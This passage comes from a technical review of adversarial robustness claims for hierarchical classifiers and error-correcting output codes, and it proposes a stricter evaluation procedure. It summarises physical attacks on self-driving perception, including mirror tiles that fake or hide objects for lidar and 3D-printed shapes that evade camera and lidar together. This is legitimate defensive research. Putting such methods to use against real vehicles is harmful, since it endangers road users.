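| Male speakers | 0.1 | 0.288 | 0.556 | 36.92% | 36.40% |

For road signs, the radius grew by 0.4% to 3.1%. The gains for round signs were small because the runner-up was usually another round sign, which the root cannot rule out. Certified accuracy improved more, especially for triangular signs.

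These figures assume that the root has chosen the right group. If its 2% error rate is the same for every shape, the 79.25% for round signs falls to about 77.7%, which is no better than the flat network. The two designs have comparable certified accuracy overall, according to the paper. A small further test used map data to narrow the round signs to speed limits at certain locations, which increased the radius more than shape alone did.

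The speaker results look much stronger, with the certified radius roughly doubling, but they are hard to reconcile with the method. Randomized smoothing estimates probabilities from a finite sample, which limits the radius it can certify. With 100,000 noisy copies and a 0.1% chance of error, the limit is about 3.8σ, and a billion copies would raise it only to about 5.7σ. The average certified radius for female speakers at σ = 0.025 is 10.2σ with the hierarchy and 4.9σ without it. Either the radii and the noise are in different units, or the probabilities did not come from counting samples in the standard way. Rescaling shares after averaging is one error that would favour the hierarchy.

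The speaker system also doesn't limit what the attacker can change, because the root and the leaf use the same recording. The attacker can perturb that recording to target either one.

### A leaf's certificate depends on the root

A top-down tree is only as robust as the weakest decision on the path. The table gives radii only for the leaves. If a recording had a leaf radius of 0.255 and its male-or-female decision had a radius of 0.10, the guarantee for the whole system would be 0.10, less than the flat network's average. The root in the speaker experiment has its own certificate, but the published averages don't include it.

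For road signs, the leaf's certificate covers image changes up to a certain size. It holds for the whole system as long as the lidar model outputs the same shape. If the attacker can change that shape, the sign goes to a different leaf and the certificate no longer applies. No single perturbation size covers both inputs, because image changes are measured in pixel values and lidar changes in centimetres.

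Mangal and colleagues show that overlooking the choice of model can make a combination of models less robust than one of its members. They tested cascades, which are not class trees, and found that accuracy under attack was almost always lower than the certified accuracy of the best single member.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues examined the lidar assumption. They put stickers on signs made of different materials and found that the lidar measurements did not change. They also trained a separate network to recognise shapes from lidar points, with about 98% accuracy, and attacked it by moving the points. The attack succeeded 98% of the time when the target was a triangle, 91% for a circle, 89% for an inverted triangle and 32% for a diamond. By their rough upper estimate, the average changes in depth were between 1.2 and 3.2 cm.

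The shape model is therefore easy to fool once an attacker can move the points. The researchers exclude such attacks because a person might notice such a large change to a sign's surface, and they exclude laser attacks on the sensor because these are difficult to carry out. The defence relies on both judgements.

### Later attacks on lidar

Laser attacks have become more powerful since then. *You Can't See Me* (2022) describes earlier work that added as many as 200 false points to a scan, and presents attacks that make real obstacles disappear from the data. According to *ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark of simulated lidar attacks, a roadside attacker can now inject thousands of points per frame, enough to form shapes that look like objects. The attacker needs to know the sensor's scan pattern, which is publicly available, but not the perception model's parameters.

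These attacks must synchronise their pulses with the sensor, and some newer sensors vary the timing to prevent this. Mirrors avoid the problem because they send back the sensor's own pulses. In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) mounted six mirror tiles, costing about $60 in total, beside a junction. The tiles reflected the test car's own body back to its lidar, and its software detected another car ahead with 74% confidence. In another test, a mirror measuring 60 by 40 cm stood between the lidar and a traffic cone, and the cone vanished from the data at all four angles tested. The car was stationary in the cone test and moved at about 8 km/h in the tile test, so neither result shows what would happen at normal road speeds.

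*MirrorGuard* (Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues, 2026) proposes a software defence against the first kind of mirror attack. The defence looks for large flat surfaces and removes points that appear to lie behind them, provided the points are also darker than their surroundings and persist over several scans. On nine recordings of the real attack, it removed 96.31% of the false car's points and kept 99.99% of the other points. Its threat model covers attacks that add an object, even if the attacker knows every setting. It does not cover attacks that hide an object, as with the cone, or attacks that use curved or moving mirrors.

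An attacker can also target the camera and lidar together. Chandrasekaran and colleagues knew of no earlier attack that did this with small perturbations, but two years later Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) presented one in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*. They adjusted the shape of a digital model of an ordinary object, such as a traffic cone, instead of its surface colours, until systems that combine the two sensors failed to detect it. The altered objects went undetected more than 90% of the time on recorded driving scenes. A 3D-printed version evaded a real lidar in 107 of 108 frames. In a driving simulator, the car hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and never hit a normal one.

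Cao and colleagues agree that stickers barely affect lidar, so the road-sign defence is sound against the attack it was designed for. But a second sensor gives much less protection against someone who can alter a physical object. The 2024 survey *Navigating Threats* describes a single passive object designed to fool lidar, camera and radar at once.

None of these attacks made a lidar model mistake one sign shape for another, and there seems to be no published test of that on a real car. The closest work is *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024), which placed cardboard resembling traffic signs and billboards beside the road. The cardboard added clusters of points to a test car's lidar data and disrupted its predictions of how other vehicles would move. An attacker can therefore add flat, sign-like shapes to lidar data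 with cheap cardboard. Making an octagonal sign register as a circle is a more specific task, and hiding a sign would leave the root with nothing to classify.

*Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (2026) combines camera images with lidar distances and the brightness of the lidar returns, which helps the system find signs because their reflective coatings stand out. Using brightness may weaken the argument about stickers, since a sticker over the coating could change how much light returns without changing the sign's outline.

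### Traffic that has to keep working

Network intruders face another limit, because malicious traffic they disguise as harmless must still work as an attack. McCarthy, Ghadafi and colleagues (2023), in *Defending against adversarial machine learning attacks using hierarchical learning*, studied a classifier with 25 classes, 24 for attacks or attempted attacks and one for benign traffic. The flat network was 91% accurate on unaltered traffic.

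McCarthy and colleagues used a method that finds the few features with the most influence on the answer and changes only those. They made the perturbations on a second flat network, the surrogate, and then tried them on the first. To keep the traffic working, they allowed changes of 0.05 in at most 2% of the features. At those settings, the altered features stayed within the ranges seen in real traffic, which they took as a sign that the attacks would still work. This evidence is indirect, because traffic can have plausible statistics and still fail to do what the intruder wants. They acknowledge that future work should also check whether the altered statistics are consistent with each other.

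Even with this limit, 90.25% of the malicious samples evaded the flat classifier. In 18 of the 24 malicious classes, every sample evaded it, but only 6% of the attempted password attacks on file-transfer servers did.

Their defence is a two-level top-down tree in which each model usually chooses among two to five options instead of 25. They tried seven ways of grouping the classes, two designed by people and five produced by clustering. Under attack, the hierarchy's F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) averaged 0.61 across the seven groupings, compared with 0.33 for the flat network. The benefit was smaller for one clustering that put most classes into a single large group.

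The improvement is hard to interpret for two reasons. First, the 90.25% and the 0.33 cannot come from the same test. With so many classes at zero, the flat network's average F1 score in the first test could be at most about 0.14, even with no false alarms. Second, the paper uses hierarchical F1 scores, which normally give partial credit for finding the right group. Under the usual definition, a system that always found the right group but found the right class only 22% of the time would score 0.61. McCarthy and colleagues conclude that their defence under attack comes close to the flat network's performance without an attack, but the flat network scored 0.89 on unaltered traffic.

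McCarthy and colleagues did not adapt the attack to the defence. They generated all the perturbations on the flat surrogate, and they discuss attacks that take the hierarchy into account but did not run any. Their result therefore shows that perturbations made for a flat network transfer less well to a tree. An intruder who knew about the tree could train a surrogate with the same structure and attack its top model directly. If benign traffic has a group of its own, flipping that one decision is enough to get malicious traffic classified as benign.

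The attacker must keep the traffic working, which limits them equally whether the classifier is flat or hierarchical, and both levels of the tree here use the same features. A design closer to the lidar one would give the top model only features that the intruder cannot change without breaking the attack, such as the protocol the attack relies on. McCarthy and colleagues did not test such a design.

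## How should a claim that a tree is more robust be tested?

Achddou, Di Martino and Sapiro (2020), in *Nested Learning for Multi-Granular Tasks*, report that an attacker needs more than twice as much noise to fool a network trained from coarse to fine labels as to fool the same architecture trained on fine labels alone. Their system is a single network with separate outputs for coarse, intermediate and fine labels, so it has no routing. They train the layers up to the coarse output first, then extend the training to the finer outputs. To get the final answer, they multiply each fine class's share of its category by the category's probability, much like the product rule.

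Both networks were attacked on MNIST's handwritten digits with the single-step fast gradient sign method (FGSM). To cause 30% of the images to be misclassified, the attack had to change each pixel by 0.022 on the ordinary network and 0.050 on the nested one. At every reported error rate, the nested network required a change 2.1 to 2.3 times as large. Both 0.022 and 0.050 are small for MNIST, where published tests often allow changes of 0.3.

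In another experiment, they increased the perturbation on each image until the fine answer was wrong, then checked whether the coarse answer was still right.

| Attack on the fine output | Coarse accuracy, ordinary network | Coarse accuracy, nested network |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 25.2% | 86.8% |
| DeepFool | 44.5% | 57.2% |
| Saliency attack | 27.4% | 82.2% |

The ordinary network here is a label-mapped classifier, while the nested network has a separate coarse output that none of these attacks targeted. An attacker who wants a coarse mistake would attack that output directly. The advantage also varies widely by attack, from 62 points with FGSM to 13 with DeepFool.

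The twofold figure comes from FGSM alone. If the nested network's boundary curves more, FGSM's single step may miss nearby adversarial images and make the boundary seem further away than it is. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) points out that FGSM should always do worse than stronger attacks, so its results are useful mainly as a warning sign when it does better. PGD with many steps and several starting points might confirm the twofold difference or shrink it to almost nothing.

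### How a tree can hide its gradients

Hard routing in a top-down tree can make a standard attack fail. Very confident node classifiers can also make the attack fail, even if the attacker replaces hard routing with probabilities.

A node with log-odds g has the probability σ(g) = 1/(1 + e^(−g)), whose derivative is σ(g)(1 − σ(g)). At g = 18, the probability is about 0.999999985. 32-bit arithmetic rounds this to exactly 1, so the computed derivative is exactly 0.

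Suppose this node is a logistic regression with a weight of plus or minus 0.05 on each of 10,000 pixel values. Changing every pixel by 0.036 in the right direction lowers g by 18 and brings the input to the boundary. But PGD gets a gradient of zero and doesn't move. A random starting point barely helps, since random changes to so many pixels largely cancel out.

Computing the logarithm of the probability directly from g avoids the rounding. The gradient is then tiny but has the right sign, which is enough for an l-infinity attack on this node alone. In an attack on the whole product, the gradients of less confident nodes can still outweigh it.

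Under top-down routing, scaling up every node's log-odds makes a tree more confident but no more robust. Multiplying them by ten, for example, turns log-odds of 2 into 20, so the probability rounds to 1, but every decision and every robustness radius stays the same. If accuracy under attack rises after this change, the attack is missing adversarial examples that still exist.

### The failure of error-correcting codes

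In 2019, Verma and Swami proposed error-correcting output codes as a defence against adversarial perturbations, because these codes can tolerate some wrong binary decisions (*Error Correcting Output Codes Improve Probability Estimation and Adversarial Robustness*). One of their codes gave each CIFAR-10 class a row of 16 positions, with any two rows differing in eight, so choosing the closest row can correct up to three wrong decisions. They divided the positions among four separate networks. An S-shaped function mapped each output to a fixed range, and the system chose the class whose row correlated best with the results.

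They argued that an attacker can fool an ordinary flat network by changing one raw score enough, but must change several outputs at once to fool a network that uses a code. This should take a larger change to the image, provided the outputs are no more sensitive to the pixels than an ordinary network's. According to Philippon and Gagné, the best coded system kept 57.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of up to 0.031 per pixel.

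Tramèr and colleagues reduced this to less than 5% with an adaptive attack, designed for the particular defence. They became suspicious because the original paper reported nearly 40% accuracy when the attacker could change each pixel by 0.5. Changes that large can turn every image the same uniform grey, which limits any classifier to 10% accuracy on ten equally common classes. Verma and Swami had cited the falling accuracy as evidence against gradient masking, but it should have fallen to 10% or lower.

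The code revealed the cause. The system applied an S-shaped function to each output, took a logarithm and passed the result through a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. The attack's loss then took another logarithm. This chain was numerically unstable and gave the attack poor gradients. Tramèr and colleagues changed the attack as follows:

1. They removed the S-shaped function and the first logarithm, and replaced the usual loss with one based on the gap between the scores of competing classes. Accuracy fell below 20%.
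2. They ran a targeted attack towards each of the nine wrong classes, since an untargeted attack can get stuck while pursuing an unpromising one.
3. They repeated each targeted attack five times from different random starting points.
4. They kept any perturbation that worked at any step, even if the attack later moved on to one that didn't.

Together, the last three changes brought accuracy below 5%. With 100 steps per run, an image that survived everything had been through 4,500 steps.

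A small detail of the attack can substantially change the measured accuracy. When Philippon and Gagné used PGD to attack their more robust version, which has a fully separate network for each position, its accuracy was 41.1% when they used only the final perturbation and 26.4% when they used the last successful one.

Adapting an attack can also make it weaker. When Philippon and Gagné attacked the average of sixteen ordinary networks, PGD reduced accuracy to 0.4%. After they removed the softmax from the averaging to expose the gradients, the same attack reduced accuracy only to 61.3%. When they also switched to the loss based on score gaps, accuracy fell to 0%. An evaluator therefore needs to run both the original attack and the adapted one.

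Researchers still propose codes as a defence, for example in *Contrastive ECOC* (2025). *Error-Correcting Output Codes with Ensemble Diversity for Robust Learning in Neural Networks* (2019) reports accuracy up to 17.4 points above Verma and Swami's system on CIFAR-10 under several well-known attacks. An adaptive attack breaks that earlier system almost completely, so outperforming it is little evidence of robustness unless the comparison used attacks strong enough to break it.

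### Attacks designed for coded outputs

In *Challenging the adversarial robustness of DNNs based on error-correcting output codes*, Zhang, Tondi and colleagues (2020) tackled the harder problem of forcing a coded system to give a chosen answer. Their attack works on the raw outputs, before the S-shaped function is applied. It repeatedly finds the output furthest from the value the target's code requires and pushes it towards that value.

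On German road signs, this succeeded for 93.3% of images, compared with 42.3% for the Carlini–Wagner attack, a standard method that looks for small perturbations. The Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded for 81.5% of images on a network with ordinary outputs, so a test using only that attack would have made the code look very effective. The code may still have helped a little. Judging from the published averages on three datasets, successful perturbations were 1.2 to 1.5 times as large on coded networks as on ordinary ones.

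*JMA* improves on this by considering all the outputs together. It calculates how each output responds to each pixel, then looks for the output pattern that gives the target class with the smallest change to the image. That pattern may not be the one closest to the original outputs. Suppose an attacker can reach the target by raising one output by 2 or another by 5, and a perturbation of l2 size 1 raises the first by 1 or the second by 10. Raising the second output by 5 then takes a perturbation of size 0.5, compared with size 2 for raising the first by 2.

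In general, if J is the matrix of these responses, the smallest perturbation that shifts the outputs by d has a squared l2 size of

dᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹d

JMA minimises this over every shift that makes the target's code the best match. The responses are linear approximations, so JMA recalculates them if the first attempt fails. The table compares JMA with Zhang and colleagues' attack at their highest-effort setting, on 200 images per dataset.

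| Dataset | Zhang and colleagues: success | Time per image | JMA: success | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road signs | 93% | 2,313 s | 98% | 9 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 99% | 2,173 s | 100% | 2 s |
| MNIST | 73% | 2,755 s | 100% | 46 s |

JMA's average perturbations were also slightly smaller in each case. On MNIST, an evaluator using only the older attack would have concluded that the code resisted about a quarter of targeted attacks, when it resisted none of those tested.

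A variant of JMA for images with several yes-or-no labels is close to what an attacker needs against a top-down nested dichotomy. It sets one condition per output, and for a tree the attacker would keep only the conditions for nodes on the path to the target. In tests with 20 labels, JMA changed five chosen labels without changing the others in 95% of cases. The success rate was close to 90% for ten labels and 26% for all 20. A path in a balanced tree over 1,000 classes has about ten nodes, so a long path alone may not stop a targeted attack. However, a single network produced all 20 outputs in these tests, and separate node classifiers could behave differently.

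### Perturbations made on another model

*Beware the Black-Box* recommends black-box tests alongside white-box ones, because a defence that masks its gradients may still fail against attacks that don't use them. In one of its tests, the attacker trains a model to imitate the defence, using the defence's outputs, and computes the perturbations on that model. The study covered nine defences, including error-correcting codes, and seven of them improved security by less than 25% compared with an undefended network.

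Node classifiers that aren't neural networks are also vulnerable to these attacks. Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms*, computed perturbations on VGG16, a neural network, and tested them on older kinds of classifier. Before classification, they converted each CIFAR-10 image into counts of the edge directions in each part of the image. Accuracy fell for every classifier, even though this coarse summary might have discarded the perturbation.

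The drops are partly misleading because Hsain and colleagues attacked the images they had trained the classifiers on. The table also gives accuracy on held-out images, which shows how much the classifiers had memorised.

| Classifier | Held-out images, no attack | Training images, no attack | Training images, FGSM at 4/255 | Training images, FGSM at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 26.9% | 54.3% | 30.4% | 13.9% |
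| Decision tree | 23.4% | 35.2% | 20.8% | 14.9% |
| Linear support vector machine | 41.3% | 42.0% | 27.4% | 17.7% |
| Kernel support vector machine | 33.4% | 74.3% | 31.0% | 13.2% |

At 4/255, the decision tree was right on 20.8% of the perturbed images, only slightly below its 23.4% on new, unperturbed images. Most of its apparent drop could therefore have occurred because the perturbed images no longer matched what it had memorised. The linear support vector machine gives better evidence of the attack's effect, since it had memorised almost nothing and still lost about 15 points. At 8/255, all four classifiers fell well below their accuracy on new images, so the main conclusion holds at that size. Testing random noise of the same size would show how much of the accuracy loss required an attack.

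FGSM did more damage than PGD in all 32 comparisons with these four classifiers. Hsain and colleagues suggest that PGD's repeated steps fit the perturbation too closely to VGG16. FGSM is therefore a poor test of the network it was computed on, but it can work well for attacking another model.

### How close attacks come to the true distance

In *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, Marro and Lombardi (2023) measured how closely attacks can estimate the robustness radius. They ran six attacks, plus random noise, on about 2,200 images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10 and kept the smallest successful perturbation for each image. They then used a solver to compute the exact l-infinity distance on networks with 2,000 to 80,000 parameters.

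On average, the attacks overestimated the true distance by about 4% on MNIST and 2% on CIFAR-10. These averages leave out the 12% of MNIST results and 16% of CIFAR-10 results for which the solver could not establish the exact distance. A faster version of the attacks did about as well and took eight hours on a desktop computer, while running the solver and the stronger attacks took about 45,000 processor-core hours. The choice of attacks mattered more than their number, and three well-chosen attacks predicted the true distance almost as well as all seven.

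If a similar set of attacks worked as well on each node of a top-down tree, it would also give a good estimate of the tree's radius. That radius is the smallest among the nodes on the path, so the percentage error in its estimate can't exceed the percentage error at the node with the smallest radius. Overestimates at other nodes don't raise this limit, and small errors don't add up over a long path.

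Marro and Lombardi warn that this accuracy isn't guaranteed for other defences. Their networks included some with adversarial training, but none with hard routing or a decoder like Verma and Swami's. Errors of a few per cent are typical only when the attacks get useful gradients or don't need them.

If the nodes are small, separate networks, an evaluator could also run the exact solver on each node along the path. Several small problems may be much easier to solve exactly than one large one. If so, top-down trees would have the advantage of being easier to check, though not necessarily harder to fool.

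### A test for nested dichotomies

These results suggest the following procedure.

1. **Specify the claim.** State the decision rule, the norm, the size limit and whether the attacker wants any error, a coarse error or a chosen class.
2. **Attack every node on the path.** Use the log-odds of each node, with several methods and random starts, and run the whole tree on each result. The linearised attack is a fast first attempt. For C4.5 nodes, search the leaves exactly.
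3. **Attack the final score directly.** Under the product rule, add up the log-probabilities along each path and try to raise each rival class above the current one. With top-down routing, use the same attack as an extra search and check its results on the real tree.
4. **Try transferred perturbations.** Compute them on a flat network and on an imitation of the tree trained on its answers, using both FGSM and PGD.
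5. **Combine the results image by image.** Count an image as robust only if it survives every attack. Two attacks that each leave 40% accuracy could together leave anything from 0% to 40%.

The evaluator also has to check that each attack has run for long enough, because accuracy that keeps falling with more effort does not yet measure robustness. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of a defence that averages flat networks trained to disagree with each other. Its reported accuracy under attack was 48%. Tripling the step size reduced this to 26%, and increasing the number of steps from 10 to 250 reduced it to 10%. Repeating the attack and adding a different method reduced it to zero.

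Existing attacks can reveal some signs that a robustness test is unreliable. Accuracy should fall to chance or below when the perturbation limit is large enough to erase the image. FGSM should not lower accuracy more than PGD when both are computed on the model being tested, and an attack transferred from another model should not lower it more than a direct attack.

The flat network should match the tree in type, total size, training images, adversarial training and tuning effort, because the choice of flat network can change the outcome considerably, as it did for Ma and colleagues. The attacker should also have the same goal and a similar number of gradient computations against each system. Running ten attacks on the tree's nodes but only one on the flat network would put the tree at a disadvantage.

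One tree and one training run aren't enough to test the claim, because different trees over the same classes can differ widely in accuracy. Both systems being compared should be tested on the same images, which makes small differences easier to detect. Even then, if they disagree on 100 of 1,000 images, the difference in accuracy has a margin of error of about two percentage points.

This kind of test would take little computation for Achddou and colleagues' claim. Their MNIST network has about 52,000 parameters, within the range that Marro and Lombardi studied, and the comparison network has the same architecture. An evaluator would need to match the training data. In their main CIFAR-10 accuracy tests, for example, the nested network had 10,000 images at each of three levels of detail, while the ordinary one had 10,000 or 15,000 images with fine labels. The evaluator could then run several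 attacks against both networks' final answers, attack the coarse output directly, and see whether the factor of two remains.
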